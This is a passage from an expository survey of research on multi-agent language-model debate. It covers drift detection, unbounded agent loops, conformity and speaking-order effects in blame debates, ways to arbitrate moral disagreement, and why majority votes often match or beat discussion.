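Becker and colleagues tried to stop drift by using a detector to check whether the latest answer is worse than the previous one. If it is, the program either reruns the round or brings in a fourth agent, which reads the discussion and gives feedback. This agent's instructions list the kinds of error the experts identified, such as repetition and excessive criticism.

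The detector is another copy of the agents' model, acting as a judge that compares the two answers without seeing the reference. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57% of the drifting rounds and left 92% of the others alone. The reported rates imply that only about 24 of every 1,000 rounds drift. The detector would catch 14 of these and raise about 78 false alarms in the remaining 976. Only 15% of its alarms would be correct, so most interventions would interrupt a debate that was not getting worse.

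To test the remedies separately from the detector, Becker and colleagues replaced the detector with an oracle, a program that has the reference answers and so detects every drop in score. An average of 49.0 out of 373 debates drifted without a remedy. The number fell by 19% to 39.7 with the feedback agent, and by 27% to 35.7 with rerun rounds. They also give a figure of 31% for the feedback agent, which they attribute in their conclusion to debates among weaker agents.

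Results with the real detector were uneven. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the agents voted after each round.

| Model and remedy | After one round | After seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no remedy | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, feedback agent | 63.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, rerun rounds | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, no remedy | 42.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, feedback agent | 40.2% | 39.4% |
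| Qwen2-7B, rerun rounds | 42.3% | 38.1% |

With Llama, final accuracy was 4.5 points higher with the feedback agent than without it, but those debates had also started 3 points higher. With Qwen2-7B, accuracy fell less with the feedback agent but ended almost the same as without it, because the debates had started lower. When the agents edited a shared draft instead of voting, Llama's accuracy fell more over the seven rounds with either remedy than without one.

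Stopping after one round would have worked about as well. Llama was right 60.3% of the time after one round without any remedy, compared with 60.1% after seven rounds with feedback. Becker and colleagues object that stopping early would lose the improvement seen in 4% to 38% of debates, depending on the task. To keep those gains, an arbiter would have to know which debates were improving.

That is especially hard for texts. Becker and colleagues tested the remedies only on multiple-choice questions, where drift is least common and answers can be checked against a reference to see whether they have become worse. A new article has no reference summary, so the oracle can't be used. The detector could still compare two summaries, but it would rely on the same kind of judgment that led the agents to change the wording.

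### Review loops that never finish

Seven rounds was a fixed limit, but some working software has no such limit. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches source code for loops in which agents can keep calling models or tools indefinitely. Among 6,549 projects, they confirmed 68 such loops in 47. Fourteen were conversations among several agents with no limit on the number of turns, and in 26 cases, whether the loop stopped depended on a model's output.

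One project asks a model for a plan and repeats the request whenever the plan is unreadable or gets rejected. If the model never produces an acceptable plan, the software can keep asking at the user's expense. Hou and colleagues found that a limit on repeated requests was missing in only 0.7% of the projects. They examined the code and didn't measure how often these loops fail to stop.

A revision loop can also have an exit condition that some texts never meet. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models repeatedly revised research papers and submitted them to model reviewers. Scores generally rose, but some human-written papers had still not been accepted after up to six rounds. The reviewers tended to give lower scores to papers that mainly exposed failures or risks. Better wording can't remove an objection to a paper's subject, so a rule of "revise until accepted" could keep such a paper in the loop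 forever.

A maximum number of rounds guarantees that a debate ends, but it doesn't depend on the text. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping a writer and critic when the answer is no longer changing or improving. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing and revising requests for telescope time, uses a rule of this kind. It stops after three rounds, or sooner if two successive drafts are more than 90% similar and the review score has risen by less than one point.

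The similarity check needs no reference answer, so a designer can use it for any text. It would end a debate in which the agents only swap synonyms, possibly before they replace a good sentence with a slightly worse one. But adding a single "not" can reverse a summary's meaning while barely changing its wording. The review score is meant to catch such changes, but its reliability depends on the reviewer.

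## Models assigning blame in everyday disputes

When agents debate who is to blame in a quarrel, they choose from a short list of verdicts, so a researcher can see when one of them changes its answer. In debates over summaries, a change of wording can be mistaken for a change in quality. Neither task has an answer key. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about blame. The verdict often depended on which models took part and which of them went first.

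### Who gives way

The disputes come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Their main debaters were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out essential information.

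In the first set of debates, two models gave their verdicts and short explanations simultaneously. If the verdicts matched, the debate ended. Otherwise, each model read the other's answer and answered again, for up to four rounds. Under the instructions, consensus was desirable, but the correct verdict was the "number one priority".

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its opening verdict |
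|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

All percentages are shares of the 1,000 disputes, including those that ended immediately. In debates with Gemini and Claude, GPT-4.1 was in effect the arbiter, although nobody had given it that role. Against Gemini, it changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of the 290 that reached agreement after an initial disagreement settled on GPT-4.1's opening verdict. Against Claude, the same calculation gives at least 214 of 245.

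The models differ in whom they blame at the outset. In its opening verdicts, GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of disputes, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini. Gemini blamed the poster in about a third of disputes, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 4%. A pair that includes GPT-4.1 will therefore tend to side with the poster.

GPT-4.1 is a more consistent judge than Gemini. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had each model judge the disputes alone, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched its opening verdicts in the debates about 86% of the time, compared with 54% for Gemini. But nothing in the experiment shows that GPT-4.1 is the wiser judge, since a model that habitually sided with the poster would also be consistent.

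When judging alone, Gemini blamed the other party in about 27% of disputes. In the debates, it did so in about 51%, before reading anything from another agent. Expecting a debate may have changed its verdicts, but the two sets of instructions also asked for different formats.

### Inertia and conformity as a formula

An agent can end up with a verdict because it gave the same one before, which is *inertia*, or because others have given it, which is conformity. To separate the two, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict $v$ gets a score:

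$$s_v = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n_v^{\text{within}}$$

The first term is model $m$'s general preference for that verdict, and the second is how strongly dispute $d$ attracts it from every model. The third is inertia: the score rises by $\alpha_m$ if the model chose $v$ in the previous round. The last two are conformity. One counts how often $v$ came up in earlier rounds, and the other counts how many agents have already chosen it in the current round. The probability of choosing $v$ is then

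$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},$$

where the sum runs over all five verdicts. Adding an amount $c$ to one verdict's score multiplies the odds of that verdict by $e^c$. The fitted multipliers are:

| What happened before | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this verdict in the previous round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| The verdict came up in earlier rounds (per mention) | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
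| Another agent has just chosen it in this round (per agent) | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1's coefficient for the current round is 2.22, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 9.20. For example, if GPT-4.1 would otherwise blame the poster with a probability of 20% (odds of 0.25), the odds rise to 2.3, or a probability of 70%, when one agent has just blamed the poster. For Claude, the same event leaves the probability at about 20%.

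The table shows why a model can tend to keep its verdict in one format and readily change it in another. In a simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1's own last verdict has a multiplier of 8.31, while its partner's earlier verdict has a multiplier of 1.30. If GPT-4.1 speaks second in a turn-by-turn debate, it has no earlier verdict of its own in the first round, and the verdict it has just read strongly influences its answer.

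The sizes of these effects depend on the form of the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added terms that let inertia and conformity reinforce each other, the fit improved and the multiplier for Claude's inertia fell from about 4.5 to 2.4, but the ranking of the three language models stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they tested separately, showed about as much inertia as GPT-4.1 but no conformity. When another agent had just given a verdict, the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one halved.

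Changing verdicts often doesn't guarantee agreement either. The small model Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdict more often than any other model, in 45% of disputes, but still failed to agree with its partner in 28% to 31% of them. In many of these debates, it changed its verdict without matching the other agent's.

### Speaking order and the stated goal

In turn-by-turn debates, speaking order had a large effect. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% did when the order was reversed. In roughly 90% of debates, Gemini immediately agreed with whichever model had spoken before it.

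The 40% agreement rate is odd because the same two models agreed in 66% of disputes when neither could see the other's verdict. Claude may have looked for something to object to in GPT-4.1's answer, or the turn-by-turn instructions may have changed the opening verdicts. The fitted multiplier of 1.03 suggests indifference, which doesn't explain the drop.

Nearly every debate among all three models reached consensus. One concerned a British man whose girlfriend wanted them to visit Disneyland in Florida and called it a dealbreaker. He wanted to keep his savings for moving house. Gemini went first and blamed the girlfriend for the demand. Claude blamed neither, since the two wanted different things, and GPT-4.1 explicitly agreed with Claude. In the third round Gemini blamed both, because the man could have looked for a compromise, and in the fourth it joined the others in blaming neither, although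 the facts of the dispute had not changed.

When GPT-4.1 opened a three-way debate and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of disputes ended with the blame on the other party. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Anyone who takes the consensus as the group's judgment is therefore partly reading off the speaking order. Running the same debate in several orders would reveal this without an answer key, just as swapping two answers reveals a judge's preference for a position. (Panels also conform on exam questions, where an answer key can show the cost.)

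Sachdeva and van Nuenen also varied the stated goal, but only in simultaneous debates. When the instructions made consensus as important as correctness, every model revised its verdict more often, GPT-4.1 most noticeably. In their figures, the share of debates without agreement fell from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT-4.1 and from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, although they write that consensus did not become more common. The share rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9%, for Claude and Gemini. Telling each agent to convince its opponent had the opposite effect, and 15% to 24% of debates then ended without agreement.

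The reasons that agents gave were easier to change. When the instructions emphasized empathy, GPT-4.1 appealed to it in 49% of its messages to Claude, up from 26%, while the number of rounds and revisions hardly changed. In ordinary debates, agents that moved from disagreement to agreement also came to cite more similar values. The arguments may have persuaded them, or the agents that switched may have written justifications to fit their new verdicts. The comparison can't show which happened.

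Agents can also lose information when they discuss a case. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used uncontroversial cases from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral judgments, and kept those that a single model judged correctly when it had the whole story. After discussing these cases, groups of agents got 19.2% of them wrong because relevant facts were lost during the discussion. On a wider set of issues, the group's final majority usually matched the underlying model's answer without discussion.

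### Opinion questions and the tone of a debate

The agents in Qian's survey-question debates almost always kept their first choice. The debates tested whether agents that express disagreement also change their minds. Each agent first answered alone. In every later turn, one agent replied to another's message. For that turn only, it was told to seek common ground, told to stress-test every position, or given no instruction about tone. It also recorded how far it agreed with the message and its current answer to the question. The other agents saw only the reply.

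Agents recorded strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly moved to qualified agreement, while groups of models from different companies disagreed on balance in about 40% of replies. Yet in two-agent debates, agents switched to a different answer in only 4% to 5% of turns.

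In another experiment, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose whatever its partner had just argued. The partner's replies then leaned toward disagreement 76% of the time, up from 26%. The partner changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

Answer probabilities, which Qian could read directly for two of the models, suggest a source for this inertia. When Qwen3.8-27B was given only the question, the option it went on to choose had an average probability of 46%. Once its own answer was part of the conversation, that probability rose to 93%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, rather than to anything in the debate.

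Models rarely switched answers, and when they did, their moral view had not always changed. When asked about homosexuality, GPT-5.6 Terra first chose "not a moral issue". It switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling objected that, in a survey, the first answer could look like avoiding the question. Terra still held that the same standards apply to all relationships, but it now read the options differently.

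These agents revised far less than Claude and Gemini did in the blame debates, but the two experiments are hard to compare. The newer models reason before they answer, and some pairs started on the same option and had nothing to settle. Qian's instructions asked for consensus on friendly turns but warned against agreeing too early on hostile ones. Even so, polite or combative wording reveals little about whether the agents hold different answers, so an arbiter reading a transcript should ask each agent for its current answer separately.

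### Majority opinion, stated values or the split

If a debate can't show which verdict is right, the arbiter needs another criterion, and one proposal is to follow what most people think. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries without producing a set that engineers could program. People can still compare concrete cases, and a computer can combine their answers. Their system for accidents with self-driving cars learned from 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people. They also cite the argument that individual moral mistakes cancel out when many people's judgments are combined. That is true of mistakes in different directions, but a prejudice that most voters share would remain.

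The main objection concerns minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine a method that represents each person's preferences as an arrow, whose direction gives the weight of each consideration, and then averages the arrows. They assume two groups, each with a single shared arrow: $\theta_A$ for the majority and $\theta_D$ for a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. The average points in the direction of

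$$\theta_C = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D.$$

It follows from their result on how often two arrows agree that the minority gets its way in this share of the disputed cases:

$$\frac{\text{angle between } \theta_A \text{ and } \theta_C}{\text{angle between } \theta_A \text{ and } \theta_D}$$

When the minority is 30% and the two groups' arrows are at right angles, the minority wins 26% of disputes. When the groups disagree more, with their arrows 150 degrees apart, it wins only 13%. A simple majority vote on each case would give it no wins.

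Majority labels can also contradict each other. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two sentences with similar content, only one of which is labeled hate speech by majority vote.

An arbiter meant to follow people's opinion also needs their actual votes, because models are poor substitutes on contested cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with commenters on 1,618 disputes from the same Reddit forum. It measured the difference between the share of commenters who judged the poster's conduct acceptable and the share of model answers with that verdict. A panel of different models came closest to the commenters, with an average difference of 22 percentage points. On disputes that split people almost evenly, the difference grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models, which often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

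Models can also reach the majority's verdict for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that models often agreed with the human majority on 500 moral questions but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises than the majority did.

The second proposal is to apply a stated set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) points out that a hard moral question may have only one faithful answer once someone has chosen an ethical framework. If the arbiter in the Disneyland dispute follows the rule that nobody is to blame for honestly saying what they want, it will blame neither partner. If its rule is that people shouldn't threaten to leave to get an expensive gift, it will blame the girlfriend. Either way, the couple can see which rule decided the matter and can reject that rule.

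However, a realistic list would contain both rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board guaranteed savings, with no caveats. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

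Zhang and colleagues then gave three models OpenAI's published rules for its own systems and asked whether particular responses followed them. Each pair of models agreed only about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from reading the same principles differently. Written values narrow the dispute, but someone still has to interpret them and decide which takes priority.

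The third proposal is to report the disagreement as the result. A majority verdict looks the same whether people split 52 to 48 or 98 to 2, and somebody seeking advice about a quarrel would want to know which. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied choices between patients who need a transplant and found that models tend to give one firm recommendation even where people persistently disagree. It argues that a system should show moral uncertainty where people do. Representing disagreement needn't make predictions worse. *Dealing with Disagreements* tested a method that keeps each annotator's judgments separate during training, and the method matched or outperformed standard models on seven subjective tasks. It was also better at indicating where people would disagree.

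Not all disagreement is worth preserving. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that comes from the question itself from disagreement caused by inattentive annotators or unclear instructions, which researchers should fix. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models struggle with this. When someone has to act, for example to allocate a kidney, a report of split opinion still needs a decision rule.

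A two-to-one vote among agents reflects the habits of three models and is very weak evidence of what share of people would agree. The vote also depends on the procedure. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents spoke for different stakeholders in a moral dilemma. After three rounds of plain debate, only 6% of groups fully agreed. Another procedure combined the agents' requested changes into a single proposal that each agent could only accept or reject, and 95% of groups agreed. It also recorded which stakeholders refused and why, so a reader could see what the consensus had left out.

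The most informative record of a blame debate would include the verdicts that agents gave before reading each other's answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave different opening verdicts in 46% of their debates and ended 17% in disagreement. Nearly all of the agreement they reached came from Gemini adopting GPT-4.1's verdict.

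## Majority votes before and after discussion

Counting the agents' opening answers in the blame debates could have produced a single verdict without any discussion. No arbitration method takes less work than a majority vote, and many debates end with one anyway. In most experiments, discussing the question first makes the vote only slightly more accurate, and sometimes makes it less accurate. Discussion also removes most of the disagreement that readers could have used to identify doubtful results.

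### Why a vote can be more accurate than its voters

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each of $N$ agents is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of agents, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

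If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of seven 71%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The majority is wrong only when more than half of the agents are wrong on the same question, which rarely happens in a large group. If each agent is right less than half the time, a majority is right even less often than a single agent. With seven agents that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

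With more than two options, a vote can be reliable even if each agent is right less than half the time. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other. For example, if each agent picks the right answer with probability 40% and each of three wrong answers with probability 20%, a vote among five agents is right 51% of the time (with ties broken at random). But if the most likely answer is a popular misconception, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

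Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time, but on half of all questions the agents all give the same answer, and only on the other half do they err independently. A majority vote among seven agents is then right 66% of the time, compared with 71% if their errors were always independent, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 80%. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, cites research showing that the errors of language models are strongly correlated, including Guneet Kohli's "Nine judges, two effective votes".

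Without an answer key, nobody can check whether the agents meet these conditions. In the Reddit disputes, a vote among a hundred copies of GPT-4.1 would mostly reproduce the model's tendency to side with the poster, and the result would look very reliable because it was nearly unanimous.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues asked how much of a debate's benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the final vote. They describe each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, the agent adds 1 to the matching count for every answer it has read.

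Suppose this agent reads the answers of three neighbors, each of which is also right with probability 0.6. On average, 1.8 of the three are right, so the agent's expected belief in the right answer is

$$\frac{3 + 1.8}{5 + 3} = \frac{4.8}{8} = 0.6,$$

which is what it was before. In any particular debate, the belief does change:

| Neighbors that are right | Probability | Agent's new belief in the right answer |
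|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.750 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the four beliefs average exactly 0.6. The average belief stays unchanged for any other starting counts too. If an agent has $n$ counts and believes in the right answer with probability $p$, it holds $pn$ counts for that answer. Reading $m$ neighbors adds $pm$ on average, so the agent's expected new belief is $(pn + pm)/(n + m) = p$. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*.

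The calculation assumes that the neighbors' average belief equals the agent's own. With better-informed neighbors that are right 80% of the time, the agent's expected belief rises to (3 + 2.4)/8, or 0.675. But those neighbors also read the weaker agent's answers, and their beliefs fall. Choi and colleagues extend their result to such mixed groups by showing that a combined measure of the group's beliefs stays constant in expectation.

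Debate can make the majority vote less accurate even if each agent stays as accurate as before. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time. If debate makes them unanimous while each is still right 60% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 60%, because a unanimous group is right exactly as often as any one of its members. If every agent instead adopts the opening majority's answer, each agent's accuracy rises to 71%, but the vote's accuracy stays at 71%, so debate has improved the agents without improving the vote.

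### Votes against debates in experiments

Choi and colleagues compared majority votes before and after debate, using five copies of one small model on seven sets of questions that ranged from arithmetic to medicine. They counted the copies' opening answers for the first vote and their answers after two, three or five rounds of debate for the second. They also tried several arrangements for which copies read each other's answers during the debates.

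| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Llama, the vote beat the best form of debate on six of the seven sets. With Qwen, almost the whole gap came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, also scored about the same with either method on the two sets that Choi and colleagues gave it. Individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the count model predicts.

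Debate did better than the vote when the agents had to predict how people had labeled an assistant's replies, the task in the collection closest to a question of taste. Llama's score rose to as much as 54.0%, compared with 49.7% for the vote, and Qwen's to 50.7%, compared with 48.7%. The gains are small, and all these scores are low. Debates among agents with different expert roles also scored slightly higher than the vote on medical questions, but clearly lower in grade-school math.

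According to the count model, debate would help if right answers had more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this with a program that had the answer key and froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, average accuracy with Qwen rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires an answer key, so they also tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer, and in another, every agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. These versions reached 75.2% and 75.8% after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but below the simple vote.

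### When discussion can beat the vote

Weighting answers by confidence can give right answers more influence without anyone knowing which ones are right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each agent score its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and more confident answers count for more. If the neighbors of the earlier agent with counts of 3 and 2 now add 1.5 counts for each right answer and 0.5 for each wrong one, its expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, and the two weights are swapped, its expected belief falls to 0.52.

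Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to report their confidence accurately. Let $w$ be the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from scaling, the reward is

$$z \log w + (1 - z)\log(1 - w).$$

An agent that states a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.1 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, it does best on average by stating 0.6. The training also rewarded agents for making good revisions to their answers after reading the others' scores.

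On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the models had not trained on, accuracy rose from 33.5% with a plain vote to 35.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. It is unclear how much of this gain came from confidence. When Zhu and colleagues also made the opening answers more varied, a version trained without the confidence reward came within a point of the full version on GPQA for both models. The training also needs questions with known answers. A model whose confidence is well calibrated on science questions might also be well calibrated on moral verdicts, but nobody could check this.

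To vary the opening answers, the program samples ten answers and starts the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen, this raised the share of debates in which at least one opening answer was right from 79% to 91%. The method does not alter how beliefs change during the debate, and it can weaken a good majority. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selected five contain two right answers and three wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, this method alone scored about two points below the plain vote with both models. In ordinary debates, the correlation between varied openings and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

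Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, go further and offer a proof that debate beats the opening vote under certain conditions. They assume that each answer reflects some interpretation of the question. One agent may take "eat up an enemy division" literally, for example, while another takes it as a figure of speech. Two of their conditions matter most:

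- At least one opening answer must fit the correct interpretation better than any other interpretation.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' answers must be independent of each other.

An agent that reads a sound answer shifts its belief toward the correct interpretation and becomes more likely to answer correctly in the next round. The independence condition is doubtful in a debate, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when agents copy each other or share strong biases.

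The proof also has a gap because it treats the opening vote as at most slightly more accurate than the average agent. By Condorcet's argument, the vote can be much more accurate, by 11 percentage points in the example with seven agents. The proof therefore supports the claim that debate makes the average agent more accurate, but not the stronger claim that debate beats the opening vote.

Hu and colleagues' own results are mixed. In 22 comparisons using seven copies of a model, mostly on tasks such as choosing the better of two responses, debate beat the majority vote in 15, lost in six and tied in one. Only five of the differences were larger than the margin of error reported for a single score, and three of those were losses for debate. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored higher with debate on all six datasets, rising from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can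 tell which response follows an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% when judging whether statements about sports were plausible.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations. When all agents are equally well informed and influential, discussion only redistributes what they already believe. When one agent has a sound answer and the others can recognize it as such, discussion can spread it. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest it was unsure.

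*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact account of what debate gains and loses relative to the opening vote. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions. On another 15% it is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and on the remaining 15% no agent does. If debate produces the right answer in 40% of the cases where a minority had it and 10% of the cases where no agent did, accuracy rises by 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 points. If debate also turns 5% of the right results wrong, accuracy falls by 3.5 points, leaving a net gain of 4 points. If it turns 12% wrong instead, the loss is 8.4 points and debate does slightly worse than the vote.

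Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave almost no gain over a majority vote with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. With the newer model, a vote among 20 separate answers averaged 71.6% accuracy over eight sets of questions, while debates among four agents with the same computing budget averaged 74.8%. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 moral exam questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%, or 12 more correct answers. The answer key for those questions may itself be open to dispute.

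### Seven judges and 600 programs

A debate can make the result look far more certain even if accuracy barely changes. Shu had seven language models from seven companies judge whether each of 600 short computer programs was correct, first on their own and then in three rounds of debate. In each round, each judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, without names, and up to 400 characters of each judge's reasoning. Shu ran a full set of tests on every program to find out which verdicts were right.

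All seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round for 291 of the programs:

| | All seven agree | Programs with a 4–3 split | Individual verdicts changed in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | |
| Round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| Round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% before the debate to 92.4% afterwards, as the number of programs it misjudged fell from 24 to 22. The judges were unanimous on eight of those 24 programs before the debate, and on all 22 afterwards. In the first round, on a slightly larger set of programs, 96% of the judges that changed their verdicts moved toward the majority they had just been shown.

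Split votes were only a weak sign of error on these 291 programs. Shu stresses that two-thirds of the majority's errors came in split votes, but the judges split on 60% of the programs. The majority was wrong in about 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones. Disagreement was much more informative across all 600 programs, where the majority was right in only 65% of the 4–3 splits, compared with 86% of the other votes.

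### Agreement without arguments

The judges might have converged because they found each other's arguments convincing. To test this, Shu repeated the first round under different conditions and compared the results on the 280 programs that were usable in every condition.

| What the judges saw before voting again | All seven agree | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Opening vote, for comparison | 43.2% | |
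| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Nothing, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared without any contact between the judges. Shu doesn't establish why, but the majority's high accuracy may explain it. If the majority is right about 92% of the programs, a judge that disagrees with it has usually made a mistake. A careful second look would correct many of these mistakes and bring the judge into agreement with the majority. Each judge would then improve on average, while the majority's verdict stayed the same.

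The other judges' verdicts mainly affected which way a judge changed its own. Even when those verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes went toward the more common one. Reading the other judges' reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. Persuasion accounts for at most that much, since the full debate also gave the judges longer prompts. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug gave up its verdict and wrote that most reviewers had judged the program correct.

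Unanimity also limits what outside evidence can do. Suppose a developer replaces one judge's vote with the result of a quick test of the program. With seven votes, this can change the outcome only if the vote was 4–3, because moving one vote turns a 5–2 majority into 4–3 at worst. The effect on accuracy is therefore

$$P(\text{4–3 split}) \times \big[P(\text{fixes an error}) - P(\text{causes an error})\big],$$

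where both probabilities in brackets refer to 4–3 splits. Shu ran a fifth of each program's tests and substituted the result for each judge in turn, which made 2,037 substitutions for the 291 programs. Before the debate, eight of these changed the outcome, all for the better, though they involved only two programs. After each of the three rounds, none did. The tests were equally good throughout, but almost no close votes remained. A developer who has outside evidence should therefore use it before the agents discuss the question. (Letting an arbiter overrule a majority of any size would avoid this limit, but the arbiter would have to know which majorities to distrust.)

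The 291 programs were easier than the rest. Shu's software dropped a case as soon as one judge's reply was unreadable, which happened most often with contested cases. Of the 277 programs that dropped out in the first round, 31% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 4% of those that remained. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277. Without that model, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so the collapse in disagreement doesn't depend on it. But hard cases were still underrepresented, and the judges might have kept disagreeing on more of them. A smaller test on math problems gave a similar result, with unanimity rising from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round and unanimous errors rising from one to seven.

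### Individual gains that leave the vote unchanged

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the same influences for each agent. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult exam questions. On 1,040 of the questions on which they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Each copy started from the same first answer in all three conditions, so Hao and colleagues could tell whether an agent that switched after reading the others would have switched anyway.

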